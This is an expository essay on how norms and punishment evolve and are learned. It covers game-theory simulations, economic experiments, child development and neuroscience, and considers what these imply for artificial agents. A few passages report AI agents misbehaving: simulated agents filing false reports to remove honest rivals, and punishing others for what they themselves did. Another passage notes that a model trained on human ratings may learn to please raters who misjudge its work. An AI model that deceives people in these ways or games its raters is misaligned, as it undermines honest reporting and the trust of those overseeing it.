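The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Each of twenty agents has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Each opportunity to cheat comes with a chance that any given other agent will see it, and an agent cheats if its boldness is greater than that chance. The cheat gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the cheating may punish it, with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The punisher then loses 2 points and the cheat loses 9. After four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave two copies and those with the lowest leave none, with occasional random changes.

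Vengeful agents lose points when they punish, while everyone benefits from the punishment. As they gradually disappear, bold agents flourish and the norm against cheating collapses. Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish anyone they see leaving a cheat unpunished, again losing 2 points to take away 9. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time.

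Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, used computing power that was not available to Axelrod in 1986 to run his metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

This happens because when almost everyone is vengeful, agents cheat only when others are very unlikely to see it. Axelrod assumed that letting a cheat go unpunished is exactly as hard to spot as the cheating itself. Agents who forgive these rare cases are therefore safe and avoid the loss that comes with punishing, so they do slightly better. As they multiply, fewer agents remain to punish either the forgiving or the bold.

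Axelrod's result also depended on some extreme penalties. In one round an agent could gain at most 3 by cheating, but it could lose as much as 171 for cheating and 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the costs and penalties of the metanorm by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They note that people grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but seldom at those who failed to grumble. Raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 instead made the norm survive in almost every run. The stronger temptation led to cheating that was easier to see, which gave the agents more chances to catch those who failed to punish it.

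A population of artificial agents that polices itself could lose the ability to do so. While no agent cheats, being willing to punish doesn't affect an agent's payoff, so that willingness can disappear by chance, and when a cheat does appear, hardly any agents react. Designers could prevent this by fixing the tendency to punish rather than leaving it to selection, or by occasionally staging a violation.

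Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this problem in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Punishers can spread if they gain more from other people's better behaviour than they lose by punishing, but only to a modest share of the population, because everyone else gets the benefit without punishing. A more moralistic strategy can take over completely. Its followers cooperate, punish those who don't, punish those who fail to punish, and so on. Once they are common, anyone who stops doing any of these things ends up worse off.

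The words in brackets follow from the same reasoning. Suppose the rule on the lake requires every agent to throw away a tenth of its catch. If nearly all the agents punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish the rule-breakers, each agent does best to throw the fish away. The argument works for any behaviour that harms an agent less than the penalty would, whether or not it benefits the group. So a group of machines that enforces its rules well could uphold a rule against telling people anything as firmly as a rule against lying to them. Competition may remove some wasteful rules if agents can leave for a better-run group, but it won't protect outsiders who are harmed by a rule that suits the members.

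Boyd later came to doubt that endless punishment explains much about people. Henrich and Boyd ask whether anybody really punishes those who fail to punish those who failed to punish. They propose that people tend to copy both whoever is successful and whatever most others are doing. If cooperation and punishment are already common, only an occasional mistake needs punishing, so punishers earn almost as much as those who leave it to them. A slight tendency to copy the majority then outweighs the difference. The weight on copying the majority, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be greater than roughly

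eφ/ρ

where *e* is the rate of mistakes, φ the cost of punishing and ρ the cost to the person punished. With a mistake in 3 per cent of cases and a punishment that costs 1 to take away 3, a weight of about 0.01 is enough. To keep people cooperating with no punishment at all, the weight would have to be above 0.5, and a society that conformist would hardly ever adopt anything new.

An artificial agent that learns partly by imitating its neighbours might have such a tendency, but one that only maximises its own score would not. Either way, the argument assumes that punishers are already common. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, suggest how they might become common. In their model, players first signal that they are willing to punish, then punish only if enough others have signalled too. Because punishing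 a free rider is less of a burden when many do it together, the strategy can spread even when few players use it at first.

Free riders can also gang up to punish contributors, but most models rule this out. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy and found that coordinated punishment can still emerge, but that opportunists and antisocial punishers limit how long it lasts. Agents on Ye and Steinhardt's social network similarly abused a sanction by filing false reports to remove honest rivals.

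### Helping insiders and fighting outsiders

Competition between groups may favour helping, but it can favour hostility too. Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 members in a generation. Each member is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant or *parochial*, meaning hostile to other groups. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02 that the group shares. Tolerant members gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant outsiders, which parochial members miss out on. Only members who are both altruistic and parochial fight. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die, the losing side also loses some of its other members, and children of the winners take the places of the dead.

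Within any group, altruists and parochials both do worse than tolerant members who contribute nothing. Neither trait could have spread alone, because tolerant altruists help the rest of their group at a loss to themselves but don't fight for it, while parochials who aren't altruists give up trade with outsiders and won't risk their lives. People with both traits do fight, and they also lose out individually. But groups with many fighters tend to defeat groups with few, and the benefits of victory go largely to other fighters.

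*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models a population whose members all start out tolerant and non-altruistic. Over thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In one, about 15 per cent are altruists, about 15 per cent are parochial, and most encounters between groups are peaceful. In the other, both figures are about 85 per cent and three quarters of encounters are hostile. A switch between them can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. The warlike state can persist with war killing 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of what the archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans.

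Choi and Bowles note that nobody has found genes for either trait, and that teaching can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders. They show that the two traits could have evolved together, not that they did. Still, companies that repeatedly set teams of agents against one another, then replaced the losers with copies of the winners, would create conditions similar to those in the model. They might get agents that are generous to teammates and hostile to everyone else. Larger groups and more movement between groups weaken the effect, because they make the groups more alike. A designer, unlike natural selection, can also choose to reward tolerant altruism.

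### Changing the assumptions for artificial agents

Nearly all of these models describe creatures that have relatives, are similar but not identical, can't rewrite their own motives or read each other's minds, and are about equally strong. Artificial agents may differ on every point, and each difference affects some functions of norms more than others. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* simulates a social dilemma linked to a second game, and finds that moral norms deter free riders and also help players coordinate and divide up roles and resources. Respect, loyalty and deference to superiors can serve everyone's interests in this way without much self-sacrifice.

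For agents without kin, relatedness (r) is zero, and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to help. Norms about looking after children and parents would lose their original function, unless the agents look after people who have them. But relatedness does not appear in the condition for cooperation in repeated games or in the public goods game, so agents without families would have just as much use for rules about returning favours and punishing cheats.

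Whether exact copies have r = 1, and so would help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, depends on their goals. Two copies that each pursue "my own catch" have identical code but conflicting aims, because "my" refers to a different agent in each. They may still cooperate if they know that they will make the same choice. Four copies that reason identically from identical information will all contribute to the pot or all refuse, so each can expect either 32 or 20, but never 44. Different information or a little randomness weakens this link. Copies would still need rules for dividing up work, perhaps more than people do, since two identical agents that meet in a doorway will both step aside in the same direction. They would also be poor at catching one another's mistakes, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the rest.

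If designers can edit motives, they can set *a* above the threshold and get contributions without punishment. They can also make agents punish even when doing so lowers their own payoff, which removes second-order free riding. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico treat care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as five ways of modifying the payoffs in a two-player game. They find that all five can be evolutionarily stable, but that a smaller set would cover the same preferences. A machine might therefore need fewer moral motives than people have.

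A designer can build a motive into an agent, but an owner can remove it just as easily. A selfish agent grouped with three that always contribute earns 44, while each of the others earns 24. If businesses copy the agents that earn most, the selfish settings will spread. An organisation that controls all the agents can repair one that misbehaves, so it has little need to deter it. When the agents have many owners, deterrence is still necessary, though it makes more sense to aim it at the owners.

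The models change most when agents can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a one-off game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else is betrayed and gets at most 1. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, and they cooperate in a single encounter without future meetings, reputation, a third party or caring.

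Requiring identical text is fragile, because one extra space would make the programs betray each other. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) describes a more tolerant program. With some small probability it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate outright. Each earlier simulation then copies that answer, so both programs cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them differently.

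Readable code can replace deterrence and much of the need for trust, but it doesn't settle what is fair. Suppose a program betrays its partner half the time if the partner always cooperates with it, and every time otherwise. On average it earns 4 and leaves its partner with 1.5. The partner would get at most 1 by refusing, so this lopsided arrangement is also an equilibrium. Like Boyd and Richerson's punishers, readable code can support very different rules, and the agents still need some way to choose among them.

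Present-day language models are also hard to predict by inspection. Another agent could examine a model's billions of numerical weights and still not know what the model will do, and the agent would also need proof that those weights were the ones in use. Such agents have to rely on cruder ways of judging each other. Pereira and Saptawijaya report in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics* that simulated populations cooperate more when their members can recognise intentions, make commitments and apologise. Apologies are useful only to agents that can't check directly whether a betrayal was an accident.

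Unequal power does the most damage to cooperation based on self-interest. Suppose one agent becomes so strong that open conflict hardly hurts it, and its payoff from mutual betrayal rises from 1 to 2. It then has reason to cooperate only if the chance of meeting again is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. At a payoff of 2.8, the chance must be at least 0.91, and at 3 or more, no realistic chance is high enough. Sanctions also fail if the weaker agents lack the resources to punish or fear reprisals, although a large number of them may still manage to punish a strong agent together. Rules that help everyone coordinate can survive, but the strong will tend to choose them.

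Caring doesn't depend on the other party's ability to retaliate. With the original payoffs, an agent that values its partner's gains more than two thirds as much as its own will cooperate with a cooperative partner, even if they will never meet again and the partner couldn't retaliate against a betrayal. Of the functions norms serve, protecting the weak is therefore the one where caring is hardest to replace. The alternative is a third party strong enough to punish the strong agent, and it would need its own reason to make the effort.

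## Experiments on norm learning and punishment in people

Economists have tested whether people will pay to punish a cheat when they gain nothing from it, and psychologists have studied how small children learn what counts as cheating. Most of these experiments use simple games, which let researchers study separately whether people know a rule, want others to keep it, and will give something up to enforce it.

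### Punishing free riders among strangers

In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which 240 students played a public goods game for real money in groups of four. Each player again had 20 units a round, and in half of the rounds players could punish one another at the same rate as in the earlier example. The groups changed after every round, so nobody met the same person twice. If a punished free rider contributed more in the next round, the benefit went to a new group and not to the punisher, so a player interested only in money would never punish.

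Yet 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once, and most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and was directed at below-average ones. The threat of punishment raised contributions from the start, when they were nearly 60 per cent of the endowment, compared with a little over half without punishment. Contributions then rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it.

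Fehr and Gächter thought that people punished out of anger. They asked the students to imagine that they had contributed 16 units and two others about as much, while the fourth had put in only 2. Nearly half rated their anger at the fourth player as 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. When they imagined being the free rider, about three quarters expected the others to be that angry, which would explain why the threat of punishment had an immediate effect. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Fehr and Gächter had already found that players punished free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard, as one would expect if punishment follows anger. This evidence is suggestive, but answers about imagined situations can't establish that anger caused the punishment.

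The results also don't show that the punishers cared about the other members. A free rider takes money from everyone in the group, so each punisher was also a victim and may have been angry only for themselves.

### Observers who lost nothing

Fehr and another economist, Urs Fischbacher, dealt with this problem in 2004 by adding an observer. In their first game, one student had 100 points and could give up to half of them to a second student, who had none. The observer had 50 points and could spend them to reduce the first student's total, with each point spent again removing three. About 60 per cent of the 22 observers punished gifts of less than half. When the first student gave nothing, the observers spent an average of 14 points, which removed 42 of that student's points. The student still had 58 points left, more than the 50 they would have had after sharing equally.

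In the second game, 24 observers watched a prisoner's dilemma. Eleven punished a player who betrayed a cooperative partner, but only five punished players who had betrayed each other, and they did so more lightly. The observers therefore treated betrayal as a worse offence when the partner had cooperated, rather than applying a flat rule against it.

Victims punish much harder than observers do. In a further experiment with 94 students, victims of betrayal spent an average of 8.4 points punishing the betrayer, while people from other groups spent 3.1 on someone who had betrayed a cooperator. Betrayal gained a player 10 points. A victim's punishment took away about 25, which made betrayal a bad choice, but an outsider's took away only about 9, so at least two outsiders would have had to punish the betrayer to deter him.

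Of the 31 students who had just cooperated with their own partner, 21 punished an outsider who had betrayed a cooperator. So did 6 of the 15 who had just betrayed their own partner. The bad actors on Ye and Steinhardt's lake similarly punished others for what they did themselves, though unlike the students, they had a stake in the outcome. Enforcing a norm and obeying it are evidently separate abilities, and a machine could have one without the other.

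*Social norms and human cooperation*, a review of this research by Fehr and Fischbacher, concludes that sanctions are decisive in enforcing norms and that the motives behind them are largely unselfish. *Do humans really punish altruistically* disputes this for people who are only witnesses. In its first experiment, victims of unfair treatment punished the person responsible but witnesses did not, and the witnesses felt mainly envy of that person's gains, with little moral anger. A second experiment suggests why earlier studies found otherwise. Fehr and Fischbacher had asked their observers to decide in advance how they would respond to each possible action, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel.

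Fehr and Fischbacher had considered the drawbacks of asking people to decide in advance, and cited other experiments in which people who did so behaved much like people who responded to real events. Envy also can't explain all of their results. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma betrayed each other, they ended with 25 points each while the observer had 40, and five observers still paid to make them poorer, though five is a small number. It is well established that victims will pay to punish, but the evidence that uninvolved people do so out of moral concern is much weaker and depends on how the experimenter asks.

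### Punishing people who contribute

Until 2008, most of these experiments took place in Western Europe and the United States. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Students punished free riders to a broadly similar extent in every city. But in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, sometimes as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*.

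Its effect on cooperation was large. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (correlation –0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no significant difference to cooperation.

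Revenge probably explains much of this. The players did not know who had punished them, but they could reasonably guess that it was a high contributor. In seven cities, students who had just been punished were clearly more likely to punish people who contributed at least as much as they did. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including a wish to come out ahead of others, resentment of do-gooders who make others look bad, and a dislike of anyone who behaves unusually. They also suggest that free riders in some cities may have felt less ashamed when others punished them, and so had less reason to contribute more.

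Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the police and courts were weaker. Sixteen groups of students are too few to establish cause and effect, but the results show that the same power to punish can have opposite effects, depending on what people think it is for. The effects would be just as uncertain in a group of artificial agents that could punish each other. Agents without resentment would not take revenge, which might be an advantage over people, but if they also lacked shame, they would respond only to the size of the penalty.

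### Punishment outside the laboratory

Few people ever pay to have a stranger fined. Someone who sees a neighbour dumping rubbish is more likely to grumble to another neighbour, make a pointed joke or stop lending him tools, and plenty of people would do nothing. Players in the experiments could take money from someone anonymously, without risking physical retaliation, and had hardly any other way to express their annoyance. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often people punish at their own expense, and they leave out gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which are easier and less risky.

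The usual reply is that laboratory games are meant to isolate a motive, not to measure how common it is. A villager who scolds a cheat may want to uphold the norm or to gain a reputation for fairness, and Fehr and Fischbacher argued that field observers can seldom tell which. Anonymity in the laboratory removes the reputational motive. The link Herrmann and colleagues found with attitudes to tax evasion also suggests that students bring their everyday norms into the laboratory. Milder everyday sanctions seem to work in similar ways, since other experiments have found that free riders may contribute more even when others in the group can only express disapproval.

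This reply convincingly shows that the motive exists. It doesn't establish how much of the order in a real village depends on people who punish without personal gain, and how much depends on gossip, which requires almost no sacrifice.

### Children who correct a puppet

Punishment presupposes that people know the rule. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether very young children understand that there is a right way to do something, or only notice what people usually do. In one of their invented games, called "daxing", an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. After the child had a turn, a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

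In comparison trials, the adult showed both methods without calling either one a mistake, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. He then did exactly the same thing. If the children simply disliked tipping, they would object equally in both kinds of trial.

The 24 three-year-olds in the study objected much more often when tipping was a mistake, and many used the language of rules, as in "No! It does not go like this!" The 24 two-year-olds also objected much more often to the mistake, but mostly with commands such as "Take the stick!" A second, stricter study tested 24 more children of each age. The children learned a game with building blocks, and Max then built something with the blocks. They protested much more if he had said he was going to play the game than if he had said he was going to build. Even at this age, then, children treat a rule as binding on those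 who have joined the activity it belongs to.

Some children probably understood the rule but were too shy to protest much, since those who had more readily helped Max with simple mistakes during the warm-up also protested more in the games.

Children can also work out a rule that nobody has taught them. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested 64 three-year-olds in four groups. An adult did something with unfamiliar objects without naming a game or saying how it should go. She caught the eye of half the children and showed them the action, while the other half only saw a stranger at another table doing it for herself. In each half, the adult either handled the objects confidently, as though she had done this many times, or looked puzzled and seemed to make the action up.

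When Max later used the objects differently, children protested more if the adult had seemed to know what she was doing. Those who had watched a confident adult protested in an average of 2.5 out of four tasks, against 1.1 for those who had watched an adult improvise. Whether the adult had been demonstrating or working alone made no difference. Copying doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Children were more likely to copy the confident adult, and may have objected because Max did something different from what they had just done. But even in trials where they had copied the action completely, children protested 70 per cent of the time after watching a confident adult and 42 per cent after watching an improvising one.

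The children concluded from one stranger's manner that there was a right way to push a block, when there was none. A machine that learned norms like this would need few examples, but it would also mistake many habits for rules.

Researchers disagree about how much the protests reveal. In a review, Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) take them as evidence that two- and three-year-olds already understand norms as applying to everyone, whoever is affected. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules defining a game are not social norms. It says that outside such games, children negotiate what is acceptable through emotional exchanges that begin in their first year, and don't treat norms as fixed rules. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) also ask what a protest about a game can tell us about children's understanding of norms.

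This objection is partly right. Nobody gets hurt if Max tips the board, so we can learn little from the experiments about cruelty or unfairness. A child also gives up almost nothing by telling off a puppet, which makes this a much weaker test than the one Fehr and Fischbacher's observers faced. But the children learned a rule, expected someone else to follow it and disapproved when he didn't, before they could have worked out what a group gains from having rules. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich base a model of the moral mind on the same two abilities, learning norms and being moved to enforce them.

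### Shared goals or approval?

Tomasello explains why a three-year-old would care how a puppet plays a game by starting with early humans, who had to find food together or go hungry. In his account, two hunters who depended on each other shared a goal but had separate roles, and each understood what anyone in a given role had to do. If one slacked, the other couldn't simply walk away, because he needed a partner. So he protested, and the slacker had reason to listen because he needed a partner too. When groups grew larger, people extended this attitude to everyone who shared their way of life, and they began to protest when someone broke with the group's way of doing things, not only when a partner let them down.

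*Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012) suggests that children protest when others break rules because they increasingly identify with their group and want to preserve its ways. According to *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, children who play a game together also make up their own rules and pass them on to newcomers.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes a simpler mechanism. Learning from reward and punishment is far older than humans, and approval and disapproval can serve as both. They can also teach more safely and specifically than direct experience. A child who learns that a mushroom is poisonous by eating it may die, while a scolding is only unpleasant. A farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the weather or his technique was to blame, but an experienced neighbour can show disapproval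 of the technique while he is using it. People with a good reputation also found partners more easily, so natural selection would have favoured those who were sensitive to approval.

On this account, people could start to develop norms without a special capacity for them, as long as their teachers' interests roughly matched their own. Otherwise, a neighbour might have feigned disapproval to harm a competitor. The paper argues that early group life was simple enough for interests to match in this way. When a whole group hunts together, for example, everyone can see who takes too much meat and wants to stop him.

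In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, children inferred a rule even though the adult neither praised nor criticised anyone. This seems to count against the theory that children learn norms only through approval. But by the age of three they had already been praised and scolded a great deal, and they may have learned from this that adults who act confidently usually act in approved ways, and perhaps even that adults like children who correct others. The two theories also differ less than they seem to, because the reinforcement paper defines a norm as little more than a regularity in behaviour. It explains how people come to act alike, which is easier than explaining why they think others *ought* to do the same.

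The reinforcement theory makes human-like norms look easier to build. Engineers already train language models partly on people's ratings, which are a form of approval. A model trained this way may well learn to do what its raters like, even when they misjudge what it did. On Tomasello's theory, the model would also need goals that it shares with others and can't achieve without them. A program that can do the whole job alone, or call up another copy of itself, may never have such goals.

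### Groups with an AI member

People may apply their norms to machines whether or not the machines have any. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) analysed the choices of 236 people who played a public goods game online. Each group had three people and a computer program. About half the participants were told the fourth member was an AI, and the rest were told it was a human. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Everyone had 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, and after each round they saw only the group's total.

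Mutzner and colleagues found that average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens when the group included an AI, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5. They had expected people to contribute less with an AI, as several experiments with pairs had found. How much a person and the other members had contributed in the previous round predicted how much that person gave next. In both conditions, contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. Participants in the two conditions also had similar views about how much a member ought to give, and they were about equally likely to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

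The experiment shows that people can reciprocate as they usually do in a group that they believe includes a machine, but not that they regard the machine as an equal. Those who thought they were playing with an AI described it more as a tool than a teammate, and most would not have blamed it if the group had done badly. They also felt slightly less need to do what the group expected of them.

Seeing only the total probably made a big difference, because if participants couldn't pick out a member who never contributed, they had little opportunity to treat an AI differently. A program that contributed all its tokens earned each participant 37.5 tokens more per round than one that contributed nothing, yet people's contributions did not differ detectably between the two. Participants also could not punish anyone. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 experiment in which participants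 believed that all their partners were machines. Those participants cooperated less than they did with people, and only a combination of rewards and punishments raised their cooperation to the same level.

We can learn very little about machines from the experiment, because the "AI" was a fixed instruction that had learned no norm and had no expectations of anyone. The most generous version would have kept contributing 100 tokens a round even if the three people in its group had stopped contributing altogether.

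## Evidence on caring from animal brains and clinical cases

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment said a free rider would make them angry, but the experiment could not test whether they would still punish without the anger. Studies of animals and patients come closer to such a test. Biologists have disabled hormone systems that seemed to produce attachment in voles, and neurologists have examined people who lost part of the brain that links emotion to decisions. If norms depend on feeling, changes like these should disrupt them, and the kind of disruption may show which feelings are involved.

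### Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their pups together. In the wild, mates are caught in the same trap more often than expected by chance, while meadow voles, a related species, are caught alone. Laboratory mice don't form lasting bonds as adults either, so much of what biologists know about attachment comes from voles.

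The research has focused on two similar hormones, oxytocin and vasopressin, which affect nerve cells by binding to receptors. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in the brain's reward circuits than montane voles, which do not pair up. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reviews experiments suggesting that this difference matters. Infusing oxytocin into females' brains led them to prefer a partner to a strange male, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. Females with extra receptors in one reward area were more affectionate to their partners and more parental towards unfamiliar pups. In males, blocking a vasopressin receptor before mating prevented the preference for a partner and the attacks on strangers that usually accompany it.

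These results fit Churchland's account of how caring began, and they made oxytocin look indispensable. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* by editing the gene for oxytocin's receptor. They produced three lines of voles, each with a different fault in the gene, and used a radioactive tracer to confirm that none had working receptors. Each vole lived with a normal mate for a week. They then tethered the mate in one area and a stranger of the opposite sex in another, and let the vole move freely between them for three hours.

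Males and females of all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with strangers, as normal voles do. Most were also aggressive to the strangers, although males of one line did not clearly treat strangers worse than mates. In the two lines observed as parents, both sexes spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did. Mothers without the receptor raised fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less milk. Mouse mothers without the receptor release no milk, and their pups die within a day.

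Berendzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why drugs disrupted bonds that gene editing left intact. The drugs may also have affected other receptors, since oxytocin can act through a vasopressin receptor. Alternatively, voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may develop another way of bonding. The team found no sign of this in the hormones they checked, but could not rule it out. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* takes the result to mean that several mechanisms overlap, and that oxytocin strengthens bonds but doesn't directly cause them.

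### Oxytocin in people

The evidence on people is weaker still, partly because oxytocin is hard to measure. Churchland herself helped to expose this problem in *Problems with measuring peripheral oxytocin* (McCullough, Churchland and Mendez, 2013), which examined the commercial tests that most researchers had used since 2004. The tests are unreliable unless a laboratory first extracts the hormone from the sample, because they also pick up other molecules. Their results differ greatly from those of older, more laborious methods, which have consistently found between 1 and 10 picograms per millilitre of blood, according to *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part II* (McCullough, 2014).

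A study that linked generosity to high oxytocin may therefore have linked it to something else. *Salivary and plasmatic oxytocin are not reliable trait markers* adds that a single reading from saliva or blood is a poor measure of a person's usual level. In many other experiments, people received oxytocin as a nasal spray, but Churchland and Winkielman (2012) questioned whether it reaches the right receptors in the brain and whether any effect on behaviour is specifically social.

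Much of Churchland's claim that attachment underlies morality still stands, because it doesn't depend on any one hormone. Mammals clearly form attachments and look after their young, whichever hormones are involved. But the vole experiments did not test whether attachment leads to morality. A vole that huddles with its mate may just like the warmth and company, without caring about the mate. Licking pups and fetching them back to the nest looks more like caring, but an animal can be a devoted parent without having norms. None of these experiments showed that voles expect one another to follow rules, or that a vole will punish another for wronging a third. Attachment therefore doesn't seem to be enough for norms, and the experiments can't establish whether it is necessary.

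If voles can bond without a receptor that once seemed essential, a machine's lack of hormones is only weak evidence that it can't care. But the voles still had the rest of a mammal's brain, and nobody knows how much of it bonding requires.

### Prefrontal damage in infancy and adulthood

Damage to the lower part of the brain just behind the forehead can change an adult's behaviour without lowering their intelligence. Patients with this damage still know social norms and conventions, according to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*. But they find it hard to change their behaviour when a choice that used to bring rewards starts to bring losses, even if they understand the rules of the task.

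In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as babies. The first was a woman of 20 who had been run over at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to scolding or physical punishment. She grew up to lie, steal and abuse people, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The second was a man of 23 who had a brain tumour removed at three months. He also lied and stole, sometimes attacked people, and did not look after his child. Neither showed any guilt. Both had normal intelligence and came from stable homes with siblings who behaved normally.

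The same team had studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood. They made bad decisions and could be impulsive, but they generally didn't steal or attack anybody, and the harm they did was mostly to themselves. In a laboratory, they could say what someone ought to do in a social situation. The two people injured as babies could not do this well. They reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to, and could think of few ways to resolve a conflict.

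Both groups did badly at a card game in which some decks pay well immediately but lose more in the long run. Healthy players learn to avoid those decks, and they start to sweat slightly before taking a risky card. The two patients never developed this response and kept choosing the bad decks, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. They could react to something unpleasant when it happened, but they did not seem to anticipate it.

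This may explain why the age at injury matters. An adult who loses that sense of anticipation has already learned many norms, partly from other people's approval and disapproval. A child who never had it may never learn them. If so, the feelings people need to learn norms include discomfort at the prospect of something bad. Concern for others may be necessary too, but the card game doesn't test this, since only the player can lose. The cases therefore give more direct support to Churchland's view that people learn norms through reward and punishment than to her view that morality begins with caring.

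Two patients are very few, and doctors are probably more likely to hear about an early brain injury if the child turns out badly. But later cases were similar. The Iowa researchers found social problems of varying severity in other people with prefrontal damage from early childhood, but not the same pattern in people whose childhood damage was elsewhere in the brain. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy with psychiatric problems whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had formed abnormally before birth. In another study, people with early damage to this region made unusually self-serving moral judgements. One of them thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

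The contrast with adult patients is imperfect. Young, Bechara and colleagues found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex judge harmful intentions abnormally (*Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, 2010). People can evidently keep their knowledge of ordinary rules while losing some of the judgement needed to apply them.

### Psychopathy and knowing right from wrong

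People with psychopathy, a personality disorder, typically feel little empathy, guilt or attachment to others. Studying them seems to be a direct way to test whether someone can understand morality without those feelings.

The best-known evidence uses a task based on the work of the psychologist Elliot Turiel. He asked children whether it would be all right to hit someone, or to wear pyjamas to school, if the teacher allowed it. By about age four, most children say that permission makes it acceptable to wear pyjamas but not to hit, and explain that hitting hurts. Turiel called rules like the one against hitting moral and rules like the one about pyjamas conventional.

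In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that the non-psychopathic offenders answered much as other adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated moral and conventional rules alike. Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't really grasp morality. Neil Levy argued that, to a psychopath, stealing is no more wrong than double-parking, and that psychopaths may therefore not be responsible for their crimes.

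*Psychopaths and blame* explains, however, that Blair's psychopaths tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who permitted them. They judged wearing the wrong clothes the way most people judge hitting. They may have failed to see what is special about suffering, but it is equally possible that, as prisoners, they wanted to look reformed and thought condemning everything was the safest way to do it.

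Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, therefore gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version designed to make strategic answers less useful. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished the two kinds of rule, though IQ and some individual features of psychopathy were related to performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

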